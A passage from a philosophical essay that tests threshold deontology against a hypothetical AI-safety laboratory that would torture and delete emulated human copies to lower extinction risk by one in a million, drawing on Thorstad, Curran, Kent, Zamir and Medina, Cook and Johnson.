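| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 in 100 trillion | 100 billion | 100 million |

One in 10 trillion is roughly the chance of tossing 43 heads in a row. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by that much saves 1,000 lives in expectation, which is enough to meet a threshold of 1,000. The surgeon may then kill his healthy patient after all, if one of the people who need organs works on AI safety and would lower the risk by that much over the rest of her career. Most significant acts probably change the risk by more than one in 10 trillion, up or down, so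 the constraint against killing would hardly ever determine whether an act is permissible.

Raising the threshold does not help. To rule out the programme with 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, the threshold would have to exceed 10 million lives per victim. It would then be wrong to torture one person to stop the hidden bomb from killing a million, and cases like that are the main reason for having a threshold.

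A threshold deontologist could instead decline to count people who do not exist yet. If extinction prevents someone's birth, nobody suffers the loss, and on Alexander's account averting something horrible counts for more than adding to people's happiness. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, explores a compromise in which the prospect of happy future lives can justify an act but never require one. If this applied to breaking constraints, the laboratory would have no duty to run the programme but would be free to do so, which would leave the copies unprotected. Leaving future people out altogether would protect the copies better, since it brings the benefit back to 8 lives per victim.

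### How a dangerous future changes the sum

Anyone who does count future people has to ask how long humanity would last if it survived this catastrophe. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) shows that the answer can greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction. His simplest model, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 percent, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

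In this model, lowering the probability of extinction this century by a fixed amount *d* is worth *dv*/*r*, so the same cut is worth a hundred times less if the background risk *r* is 20 percent than if it is 0.2 percent. If the risk stays high, whoever survives this century will probably die out in one of the next few, so surviving it gains less. Yet people usually cite a high risk of extinction as a reason to do more about it.

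The main exception is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, the view that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. The table applies his models to the example programme, assuming each century contains 10 billion lives.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected lives the programme saves | Expected lives saved per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for ever | 5 million | 5,000 |
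| 20% for ever | 50,000 | 50 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 80 million | 80,000 |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% | about 52,000 | about 52 |

If the threshold is 1,000 lives per victim, the programme passes in the first and third rows and fails in the others. Whether the laboratory may torture people would then depend on how dangerous the world will be thousands of years from now, which nobody can know. Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. However, he sets aside the argument, which an AI laboratory would probably use, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

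### Requiring a real chance of success

The expected-lives reading permits so much that one might want to add a minimum probability. The minimum could apply to the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts. Ord's estimates, which Kattan reproduces in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, so the programme would pass a 5 percent minimum.

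A programme that lowered the danger by one in a trillion would also pass, because this test ignores what the research achieves. The test also gives the wrong result for small dangers that someone could remove completely. Eliminating a 1 percent risk of extinction would save 80 million expected lives, ten thousand times as many as the one-in-a-million programme, yet it would fail. The result also depends on how people describe the danger. A risk of 10 percent a century is about 0.1 percent a year if spread evenly, and one could divide it further by company or type of accident, so a laboratory that wanted approval would describe the danger as broadly as it could.

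It seems better to require the act itself to have a substantial chance of averting the catastrophe. This captures much of the difference between the programme and the hidden bomb. If the minimum were 5 percent, the programme would fall short by a factor of 50,000. But suppose 50,000 laboratories ran similar programmes, each of which lowered the risk by another one in a million. Together they would lower it by five percentage points and so meet the minimum, even though they would have 50 million victims and each programme would be wrong on its own. Here, as when trials are bundled into a programme, making the project bigger makes it permissible.

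In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran faces a similar difficulty about whom to help. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a nearby city. The government can pay for either an engineering project that would protect them or treatment that would save one dying patient. The project will almost certainly save nobody, but it seems obvious that a government may choose it. Curran first suggests justifying many such projects together, since a large enough set will probably save someone. If the risks were independent and each 0.05 percent, it would take about 1,400 projects to make saving someone more likely than not.

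She points out that a useless project could then "piggyback" on the useful ones. This is wasteful when the projects only cost money, but intolerable when they involve torture, because a laboratory could add a trial that taught nobody anything and defend it by citing the results of the others.

She also suggests asking why the chance of success is low. The engineering project would work if the volcano erupted, and its chance of saving anyone is small only because an eruption is unlikely. By contrast, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10, the example programme's research prevents only one in every 100,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Requiring a remedy to meet a minimum level of effectiveness would permit the project and forbid the programme, which seems right.

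This test also depends on the description. If the research would completely prevent a rare kind of failure responsible for one in 100,000 AI catastrophes, the laboratory could claim to have a perfect remedy for that failure. Broad descriptions make it easier to meet a minimum for danger, while narrow ones make it easier to meet a minimum for effectiveness. Applying both minimums to the same description would stop the laboratory from switching descriptions. But an act that passed both would have to change the overall probability substantially, and that is the kind of requirement that 50,000 laboratories could meet together.

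### Small claims against a grave one

The remaining reading is based on what each person affected stands to gain or lose. Curran imagines an unconscious man on a railway track. A bystander can save him by stopping the train, but this will make all the passengers late. It seems that she must stop it however many passengers there are. Yet few people think that numbers never matter. Many would save ten people from paralysis in all four limbs rather than save one from death.

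Limited aggregation explains both judgments. Aggregation means adding up benefits or harms to different people, and on this view we may add up claims only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the gravest claim on the other side. Paralysis is relevant to death, but being late is not, so no number of delays can outweigh the man's life. Thomson's thesis about headaches is stricter, since it implies that even a billion deaths would not add up to justify a murder.

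Mogensen uses a similar example against what he calls the Stakes Principle, the idea that constraints become insignificant when enough value is at stake. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. With enough viewers, the total enjoyment at stake can be as large as we like, but many people think we should still rescue him. The example shows that a large total does not always settle what we should do. It does not refute threshold deontology, because someone can think that no amount of enjoyment from football justifies leaving Jones in pain, but that preventing a million deaths would justify torture.

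Alastair Norcross argued that people who refuse to trade a life for headaches are inconsistent about small risks. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) restates his argument with three harms: one death, 5 million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 5 million people. Most people think the death is worse than the headaches. They also think that exposing a city to a gas that imposes these risks, and would kill five people on average, is worse than the one death. But they see nothing wrong with 5 million people driving to buy headache pills, even if each drive carries the same risk, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risks. These rankings form a cycle, which Norcross would break by accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

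Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the risk of driving as practically zero because it is familiar, but exaggerate the risk from an unfamiliar gas. This is plausible as psychology, but if the two probabilities are equal, at least one of these reactions is mistaken, and the explanation does not show which. A better reply is that each driver accepts a risk to cure his own headache, while whoever releases the gas imposes the risk on other people. Neither reply excuses the laboratory, which is certain to torture some people in order to reduce other people's risks very slightly.

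Curran argues that tiny reductions in risk cannot add up to outweigh a grave claim, using a test based on Alex Voorhoeve's work. A claim is relevant to someone else's graver claim only if you would be allowed to protect your own interest rather than save the other person. You may refuse to lose your legs to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache. Suppose that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. So a very small risk of death, like a headache, is not relevant to a likely death.

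Curran then describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. That would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each person in the country gains only a five-in-ten-million reduction in the risk of death, and on Curran's argument 100 million such gains cannot outweigh the patients' claims.

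The example programme gives each beneficiary twice as large a reduction in risk, one in a million, but that is still far too small to pass Harry's test. The laboratory would also torture and kill the copies itself, whereas Arthur would only be failing to save the patients. A deontologist who thinks Arthur should pay for the treatment therefore has even more reason to condemn the laboratory.

### If the catastrophe came

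An obvious reply is that an AI catastrophe, if it came, would kill all 8 billion people, rather than take a one-in-a-million chance of life from each. On this view, we should compare what people would actually suffer in each outcome, not their prospects beforehand.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a fatal disease and needs all five to survive. The same doses could instead protect five healthy people, one dose each, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease and die. If we compare prospects, Bernard's claim is much stronger, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces only a one-in-five risk. If we compare outcomes, the claims are equal, because one person will die either way.

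Comparing outcomes would help Arthur if the 100 million people faced independent risks, because the research would then save about 50 of them. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Curran concludes that Arthur has to consider 100 million separate claims against death and discount each by 99.99995 percent, the chance that his donation makes no difference. After that discount, the claims are again too weak to compete with the patients' claims. Arthur cannot tell the ten patients that other people will die if he saves them, because his donation would almost certainly not have saved anyone.

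Kowalczyk suggests reversing the order, so that we first judge whether the harms are comparable and only then discount them for probability. Death is comparable with death, so the claims of the 100 million would add up. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compared the harms before discounting, no amount of convenience could justify even the smallest risk to the islander, and by the same reasoning we could hardly do anything.

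The reply succeeds against that procedure, but it does not show that deaths should count for less because they would all happen together. Suppose everyone on Earth faces an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. About 8,000 people will die, and on Curran's view their claims can add up. If everyone instead shares a single one-in-a-million risk, Curran's view does not let their claims add up, although each person is just as likely to die. The laboratory could not name, or even expect, any survivors who would owe their lives to the research. But extinction is, if anything, worse than 8,000 scattered deaths, and it seems wrong to ignore a risk because it threatens everyone at once.

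Mogensen makes a related objection. If small chances could never outweigh a certain rescue, we would have to save one dying patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save billions. Comparing outcomes avoids this result for an ordinary disease, because the vaccine will certainly save people. But if the disease had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving and would then kill everyone, comparing outcomes would still require us to save the one patient, however large the population was.

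At some point, chances must also become large enough to count. If the programme lowered everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points, each person's claim would pass Harry's test, since nobody has to accept a 10 percent risk of death to save a stranger. The claims start to add up somewhere between one in a million and one in ten, and Ellis would ask why they start there. Enough laboratories working together could also pass this point. Curran does not treat her argument as decisive. She thinks a plausible theory should save the man on the track and also let us work to prevent catastrophes, but suspects that no consistent theory can do both.

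### The collider

A useful comparison for the programme is an experiment that might slightly raise the risk of extinction. Around 2000, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States were preparing to smash heavy atomic nuclei together in a new collider. One speculative worry was that this would create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. There were strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. To provide further reassurance, a panel of physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

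Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The panel's leader called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that the collider would never have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also argued that society should be at least as averse to a small chance of losing everyone as to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. On this view, the risk is worse because extinction is all or nothing, whereas Curran thinks this weakens the victims' claims.

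If Kent may count 120 expected deaths against a collider, it looks inconsistent to disregard 8,000 expected lives in favour of the programme. A deontologist can reply that she counts both, but at different rates. The physicists would be exposing other people to a risk of death, which constraints protect against. The laboratory wants to break a constraint to reduce a danger that others created, so it needs a much larger benefit, such as 1,000 lives per victim. This explains why 120 expected deaths could stop the collider while 8,000 expected lives do not justify the programme, but it still relies on multiplying probabilities by lives in both cases.

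A supporter of limited aggregation can treat the cases differently without relying on a ratio, because whether a claim is too small to count depends on what it is weighed against. A risk of 2 in 100 million is trivial beside a year of torture, but not beside most people's interest in the physics of atomic nuclei. The claims of 6 billion people could therefore add up against the collider even if they could not against the copies. The physicists' careers are harder to deal with, because if a career is important enough to make so small a risk irrelevant, it would be permissible to run the collider however many people it endangered, which is hard to believe.

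Some people in the collider debate suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die of natural causes. Likewise, the laboratory's critics should not dismiss the benefit merely because the remaining danger is much larger. If an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, the 8,000 expected lives saved are a tiny part of the 800 million at stake, but they still count. A company also cannot cite a one-in-a-million benefit to justify torture if it dismisses a one-in-a-million risk from its own products.

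The physicists and the laboratory also have to prove different things. The physicists had an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that to judge whether such a limit is reassuring enough, we should assume the worst case, that the risk is as high as the limit allows, and ask whether we would still go ahead. For the laboratory, the worst case is that the research achieves very little, so a finding that it lowers the risk by *at most* one in a million would justify nothing. The laboratory needs evidence that the research lowers the risk by *at least* that much.

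### Can anyone estimate one in a million?

Such evidence would be very hard to get. Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere and ending life on Earth had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for the figure. The scientific report on the question argued that the disaster would not happen but gave no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested decades later that Compton had made the number up.

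The collider scientists made mistakes too. One group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it. The CERN panel said that its limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, although the limit was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. These were capable physicists writing about physics, and it is much harder to predict how a study of altered minds will affect the behaviour of future AI developers.

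Nobody could measure the effect directly. To detect a change of one in a million in a 10 percent risk, a standard randomized trial would need more than a trillion Earths in each group. The laboratory would instead have to multiply guesses, such as the chance that the results are new, that developers learn of them, that they act on them, and that this prevents a disaster. If each of these four guesses were three times too high, the final estimate would be 81 times too high, and the programme would save about 99 expected lives while killing 1,000 people.

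The original risk is also uncertain. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 10, and the research prevented one in every 100,000 such catastrophes, it would save about 2,700 expected lives instead of 8,000. His figure for AI also covers disasters that would not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction may be lower still.

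The research might also raise the risk of catastrophe, for example by showing someone how to remove an emulation's scruples. Suppose the researchers think there is a 60 percent chance that their results will lower the risk by one in a million and a 40 percent chance that they will raise it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600, or 1.6 for each person tortured and killed. If the odds were reversed, the programme would cause 1,600 expected deaths in addition to those of its 1,000 victims.

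The example programme avoids these problems only because its estimate is correct by stipulation. Kent recommended that society agree on acceptable levels of risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help assess its risk. Both precautions would make sense for a laboratory that wanted to harm emulations, since the researchers' only possible excuse would depend on a number they had estimated themselves.

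## A formula for overriding rights: does the threshold view collapse into consequentialism?

Even with a trustworthy estimate of the benefit, the laboratory would need a way to weigh it against the copies' rights. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina offered one in their 2010 book *Law, Economics, and Morality*. Standard cost-benefit analysis approves a policy when its benefits exceed its costs, whoever bears them. Zamir and Medina wanted to keep this method but add constraints that only a large enough benefit can override. They proposed writing these constraints as mathematical functions. In a reply to Alexander and other critics, also called *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2011), they repeated their claim that the functions make the analysis of constraints more rigorous.

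The formulas also strengthen an old suspicion about threshold deontology. If a right is a number that a larger number can exceed, it is unclear how the view differs from consequentialism.

### Three threshold functions

Tippit (2014) sets out the main formulas in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*. Each formula combines the benefits of an act (*B*), its costs (*C*) and the weight of the constraint it would break (*K*) into a number, *T*. The act is permissible if *T* is positive.

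- Additive: *T* = *B* − (*C* + *K*)
- Multiplicative: *T* = *B* − *K* × *C*
- Combined: *T* = *B* − *K*₂ × *C* − *K*₁

We can apply them to the example programme by measuring every quantity in lives. Each trial saves 8 expected lives and kills one person. Not counting the year of suffering favours the laboratory but keeps the arithmetic simple. The weights in the table are only illustrations.

| Function | One trial | Whole programme |
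|---|---|---|
| Additive, *K* = 1,000 | 8 − (1 + 1,000) = −993 | 8,000 − (1,000 + 1,000) = 6,000 |
| Multiplicative, *K* = 1,000 | 8 − 1,000 × 1 = −992 | 8,000 − 1,000 × 1,000 = −992,000 |
| Combined, *K*₁ = 500, *K*₂ = 5 | 8 − 5 × 1 − 500 = −497 | 8,000 − 5 × 1,000 − 500 = 2,500 |

The additive function subtracts the constraint's weight only once, however many people the act kills, so its results are almost the same as those of the excess view. It implies that running 142 trials is wrong but running 143 is permissible.

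The multiplicative function is the per-victim view, so the laboratory gains nothing by bundling its trials. The laboratory would meet the threshold only if *K* were below 8.

Combining the two has some appeal, since one might think both that crossing the line at all is a serious matter and that each victim adds to the wrong. But *K*₁ is counted only once, so its share per victim shrinks as the programme grows. With the weights in the table, 167 trials are enough for the programme to pass. It fails at every size only if *K*₂ is at least 8.

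Zamir and Medina also allow a formula that puts the constraint on a different scale from the benefits and costs, *T* = ln(*B* − *C*) − *K*, where ln is the natural logarithm. It gives the same verdicts as the additive function with a different weight, because ln(*B* − *C*) exceeds *K* exactly when *B* − *C* exceeds *e*<sup>*K*</sup>. A weight of about 6.9 on the logarithmic scale is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 1,000 lives.

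The combined function becomes ordinary consequentialism when *K*₁ is 0 and *K*₂ is 1. According to Tippit, very high weights produce absolutism, but this is true only while the benefits are limited, because no finite weight can make a right hold whatever the consequences. A weight of 10 billion lives would forbid killing one person to save everyone now alive, yet it would permit the killing if enough future people counted.

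A threshold function can also weight different kinds of benefit differently. A supporter of limited aggregation could give one-in-a-million reductions in risk a weight of zero. *B* would then be zero, and the programme would fail under all three functions. Much of the moral disagreement is therefore about what to include in *B*, which cannot be determined from the formula.

The function determines only whether an act is permissible. The choice among permissible acts is a separate step, normally made by cost-benefit analysis, though Zamir and Medina let some benefits take priority over others, as lives do over money. Suppose the laboratory could run a larger programme that kills 1,400 people and saves 8,500 expected lives. Both programmes pass the additive test with a weight of 1,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the larger one because its net benefit is 7,100 lives instead of 7,000,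 although it kills 400 more people to save only 500 more. A threshold deontologist should apply the test again to the difference between the programmes. Since 500 − (400 + 1,000) is −900, the laboratory may not choose the larger one.

### Wonnell's objections

Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, questions whether mathematical functions are the right way to think about the limits of rights, because moral judgements can change abruptly and following a rule does not feel like doing a calculation. He also argues against a constant ratio, such as the one in the multiplicative function. We might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if this saves 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But requiring the same ratio would rule out dropping an atomic bomb that killed 10 million innocent people and saved the whole human race, then 7 billion, because that is only 700 to 1.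 Wonnell thinks the two issues are morally separate and that no linear rule fits both.

This example doesn't properly test the ratio, because the 10 million will presumably die with everyone else if nobody drops the bomb. Like the passengers on the hijacked plane, they lose little by dying in the explosion. A better test would put the victims in a space colony that the disaster would never reach. Dropping the bomb still seems permissible in that case, though less obviously so.

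Even if Wonnell is right, abandoning the constant ratio does not justify the programme. The required ratio could fall slowly as the number of victims rises, so that killing *n* people might require saving 1,000 × *n*<sup>0.97</sup>. This rule permits the bomb, and for ten victims it requires saving about 9,300 lives, close to the figure Wonnell started from. For the programme's 1,000 victims it requires about 813,000, roughly a hundred times as many as the programme saves in expectation. The laboratory would do better to argue that saving humanity is a separate issue to which no ratio applies. But the programme has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity, whereas the bomb is certain to do so.

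Wonnell also disputes how Zamir and Medina treat governments. They hold that constraints apply to public decisions but that governments have no options (permissions to do less good than they could). It seems to follow that a government laboratory would have to run a programme that met the threshold, while a private laboratory could refuse. Anyone who dislikes the idea of a state having a duty to torture has a reason to reject this asymmetry.

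His last objection is that officials could easily abuse the theory. Somebody has to decide which acts the constraint forbids and when it gives way, which leaves room to justify policies officials want for other reasons. In the laboratory's case, they could deny that deleting a copy with a backup is killing, or choose the additive function over the multiplicative one. The formula would then make the decision look more objective than it was.

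### Whether the view is still deontology

The worry that the threshold view collapses into consequentialism raises three separate questions: what to call the view, whether it gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism, and whether its constraints would ever stop anyone in practice.

*Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (Cook 2017) answers the philosopher Saul Smilansky's charge that threshold deontology should not be called deontology. Suppose terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing the person may be the right decision, but denies that anyone can make it as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice". He calls anyone who approves a pluralist, someone who cares about both constraints and consequences and lets each sometimes prevail. He thinks the name matters because calling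 this view deontology hides how mixed common-sense morality is.

Cook replies that the mixture is very uneven. A threshold deontologist agrees with an absolutist in nearly every case, because only a disaster can override a constraint. She also has to judge how serious a wrong is before she can ask what would justify it, and in daily life she keeps to constraints without calculating. Cook concedes that a view with low thresholds might really be pluralism, and that even an 80 to 20 weighting of constraints against consequences would be hard to defend as deontology. But he reads Nagel's example of fifty deaths as a weighting of 50 to 1, which he thinks is enough for the view to count as deontology.

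The point about agreement with absolutists is weak, because it depends on how often disasters threaten. If there were a hidden bomb every week, a threshold deontologist would side with consequentialists far more often without changing her mind about anything. The point about weight is better, though it makes deontology a matter of degree. It also makes the laboratory harder for a threshold deontologist to defend, because justifying a single trial would require a threshold of eight lives or fewer, and on Cook's account a view with so low a threshold would hardly be deontology.

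Johnson goes further and denies that the view needs two basic values. She considers a mixed theory, in which the victim's dignity competes with other people's welfare, and finds that it gives the wrong account of remorse. If the two values simply compete, overriding either should leave the same kind of remorse. But someone who refuses to murder one person to save two has reason to be sad about the two deaths but not to feel responsible for them.

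Johnson therefore derives both the constraint and its limit from respect for persons. Following Frances Kamm, she calls people inviolable to the extent that others may not harm them and, following Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, unignorable to the extent that others may not allow them to come to harm. An absolutist makes people more inviolable but easier to ignore. The absolutist may claim to have considered the 10,001 people a bomb will kill, but Johnson finds this insincere if no number of them could have changed the decision.

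An absolutist can fairly reply that the people in danger change what she does whenever she can save them without breaking a constraint. A doctor who refuses to take organs by force may still work all night for the patients who need them, so she is not ignoring them. Johnson therefore has not shown that respect requires a threshold. But she has shown how someone could accept a threshold while valuing nothing except respect for persons, and that is enough to answer Smilansky. The label matters little anyway, because a pluralist who requires 1,000 lives to be saved for each victim protects the copies exactly as well as a deontologist who requires the same.

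### The same verdicts under another description

The charge of equivalence is more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, citing a 1982 article by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, that threshold deontology with a sliding threshold may always give the same verdict as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. For example, suppose a consequentialist counts each person she kills as 1,000 deaths and each death she fails to prevent as one. She will kill a person only if this saves more than 1,000 others, as the multiplicative function requires.

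Sanchez (2006), in *When Is a Side Constraint Not a Side Constraint?*, describes the result as consequentialism "with a huge thumb on the scale". He argues that, seen this way, it is mysterious why harm to one person should count for more than worse harm to hundreds of others. Counting everyone equally starts to seem fairer, which would bring us back to ordinary consequentialism.

To match what deontologists believe, however, the extra weight must attach only to the agent's own acts. Suppose a rival will torture and kill two copies unless the laboratory tortures and kills one. If every such killing counted as 1,000 deaths, no matter who did it, the laboratory should go ahead. A deontologist would refuse, so the laboratory's own victim must count for 1,000 and the rival's victims for one each. The weight must also depend on when the agent acts. Suppose a researcher knows that unless she kills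 one copy in a trial today, she will give in to pressure and kill two tomorrow. Many deontologists think she must still refuse today, which means that her own killings tomorrow must count for less than her killing today.

Most consequentialists would not recognize this theory, because they think an outcome is equally good or bad whoever brings it about. Here, its value depends on who is judging it and when. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, explains that Sen explored dependence on who is judging without recommending it. Sen compared moral evaluation to looking at a mountain. Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective.

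Regan finds the comparison unconvincing. Everest looks different from the two places because different patterns of light reach the eye. But if Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and a neighbour are judging the same broken leg, and no "moral light" explains how it could be a worse event from where Jones stands. Perhaps Jones should care more about it than the neighbour does, but that is a different claim.

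Regan's main objection is that a theory of this kind no longer explains right and wrong by how good the consequences are. Suppose a researcher refuses to run a trial, and 8 expected lives are lost. A regulator who has no part in the trial might say that she acted rightly, although he judges the outcome worse than the alternative. He therefore cannot explain why she was right by citing the value of the outcome. If he says that she brought about the outcome she was supposed to bring about, he is relying on a duty, and calling that outcome good adds nothing to the explanation.

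The same technique would also turn absolutism into consequentialism if we counted an agent's own murders as infinitely bad from her point of view. Nobody thinks this makes Kant a consequentialist, so we can't conclude that two theories are the same because they give the same verdicts.

Sanchez's question about the thumb on the scale still needs an answer. He suggests that reasons about dignity and reasons about consequences belong on different scales, and that a person facing an extreme case chooses which scale to use. He admits that there may be no systematic way to choose. His suggestion avoids assigning torture a weight measured in lives, but it doesn't help the laboratory decide whether its case is extreme enough.

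Cook answers that a constraint's stringency is intrinsic to it. We can tell how stringent a constraint is from the number of lives that would override it, but that number is not what makes it that stringent. This is the right kind of reply because it concerns what explains the verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves, but Cook does not say what intrinsic stringency consists in. Thomson's proposal, which measures a claim by what the victim stands to lose, provides part of the missing account.

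Johnson's appeal to remorse is weaker here than it was against Smilansky. A consequentialist who gave her own killings a huge weight could also say that remorse is fitting after she kills someone but not after she fails to prevent a death. Remorse can distinguish the two theories only if it leads to something they disagree about, such as what the killer owes the victim afterwards.

### When extinction is always the stake

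The practical objection is that if future people and tiny probabilities count in full, a laboratory working to prevent extinction could override any constraint.

Cook's claim that thresholds are rarely reached does not help, because a laboratory that works on catastrophes can always cite one. The charge may even revive Smilansky's, because by Cook's own standard a view whose constraints are almost always overridden would not be deontology. A remark by Nagel that Cook quotes in a footnote is more useful. Nagel would keep to the restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The programme would fail the certainty condition because its benefit is large only on average, although it is hard to say how much certainty to require.

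Johnson's appeal to remorse does not help either, since remorse after one killing does not prevent the next. She does not say where the threshold lies, and doubts that any theory of its foundations will locate it. But her test of sincerity can be applied to the laboratory, though she does not discuss this use. If it is insincere to claim to consider people when considering them could never change the decision, the laboratory cannot claim to respect the copies when it would find the stakes high enough to justify harming them in every realistic case. This gives a deontologist a reason to reject any way of counting benefits under which the constraint would never affect a realistic decision.

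Johnson also restricts what can count towards a threshold. On her view, saving a species of tree could not justify breaking someone's little finger, except through the effects on people and animals, because trees have no dignity to respect. The same reasoning could exclude people who would never exist if humanity died out, which would bring the programme back to 8 lives per victim. A consequentialist may object that this adjusts the theory to get the desired answer, and to some extent it does. But thresholds are supposed to be exceptions to a rule, so a reading on which the rule rarely applies is a poor one.

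The laboratory's incentives may matter more than any of this. Tippit describes a model by the economist Matthew Rabin that compares two people whose activity might harm others. One weighs the expected harm against her own benefit. The other follows a rule, refusing to act if the probability of harm exceeds a limit and ignoring the harm otherwise. Rabin shows that if people can influence their own beliefs, the one who follows the rule is more likely to cause harm. This could happen because, once she believes the probability is below the limit, more evidence can only prevent her from acting. A laboratory whose estimated benefit is just above a threshold has the same reason to stop investigating.

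Wonnell cites the legal scholar Christopher Kutz's warning that governments that accept thresholds may overuse torture. Wonnell suggests that when people call rights "inalienable", they are often expressing a practical fear of what officials would do with the power to override them. A threshold deontologist can share that fear, and could support an absolute legal ban on harmful experiments on emulations while thinking that such an experiment might in principle be right.

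### What the laboratory would still owe the copies

Suppose a version of the programme lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. It would save 1.6 million expected lives, or 1,600 for each person tortured and killed, which meets a threshold of 1,000 lives per victim. If only consequences mattered once the threshold was met, the copies' rights would have no further effect.

Johnson thinks the constraint still applies above the threshold, and uses a distinction from Thomson to explain how. An agent infringes a constraint by acting against it, and violates it only if doing so is impermissible. Acting against the constraint is permissible above the threshold, so it infringes the constraint without violating it. Johnson denies that such an act is wrong, while Cook thinks it remains wrong to some degree even though it is the right thing to do overall. Their disagreement is mostly about wording,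 since both think the agent has done something to the victim that calls for a response.

Necessity is one requirement that survives. If the constraint still applies, the laboratory must justify breaking it, and it cannot cite benefits it could have achieved without breaking it. Suppose a slower, harmless method would save 1.5 million expected lives. The harmful programme then adds only 100,000, or 100 per victim, which is far below the threshold. A consequentialist would still choose the harmful programme, because it saves 100,000 more people and kills only 1,000.

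The laboratory must also use the least harmful means, and the example programme breaks this requirement by deleting each copy when it could store the copy instead. The programme has no harmless way to get its results, but they come from the year of suffering, not from the deletion. The benefit could therefore justify at most the suffering, and not the killing.

The clearest difference between a threshold deontologist and a consequentialist who gives extra weight to her own killings is over compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a duty outweighed by a stronger consideration may still require apology and compensation. Suppose the laboratory has stored the 1,000 copies and now has enough computing power either to repair and run them or to run 1,100 new emulations who would be just as happy. A consequentialist who thinks it good to create happy people would choose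 the new emulations. A threshold deontologist would say that the laboratory owes the computing power to the people it tortured, and that the new emulations, who do not exist, have no claim to it. The extra weight on killing does not produce this result. The consequentialist could add another weight for honoring her debts, but she would then be reproducing deontology by adding a weight for each duty.

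The laboratory should also acknowledge what it did. Johnson would expect the killer to feel remorse and to find some way to memorialize the victim's life. For a laboratory, this could mean publishing a record of every trial and telling the repaired copies the truth. Such a record would make it harder to describe the victims as failed runs. The laboratory cannot apologize to people it has deleted or compensate them, which is another reason to store people rather than delete them.

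### Where the two views still disagree

The table compares a consequentialist who maximizes expected lives with a threshold deontologist. Unless otherwise noted, the threshold is 1,000 lives per victim, only people now alive count, and the suffering adds nothing to the total harm.

| Assumption | Consequentialist | Threshold deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| The original programme | Approves | Forbids |
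| A fixed threshold of 1,000 for the programme as a whole | Approves | Permits |
| The year of suffering is as bad as eight deaths | Rejects | Forbids |
| The research lowers the risk by 1 in 5,000 | Approves | Permits |
| The same, but a harmless method would save 1.5 million lives | Approves | Forbids |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count in full | Approves | Permits |

For a programme with 1,000 victims and no harmless alternative, the threshold view and consequentialism disagree when the programme lowers the risk by more than 1 in 8 million but less than 1 in 8,000. Both reject the programme below that range, because it kills more people than it saves, and both allow it above. With Nagel's figure of fifty, the upper limit falls to 1 in 160,000. The example programme lowers the risk by one in a million, which is within the range on either figure.

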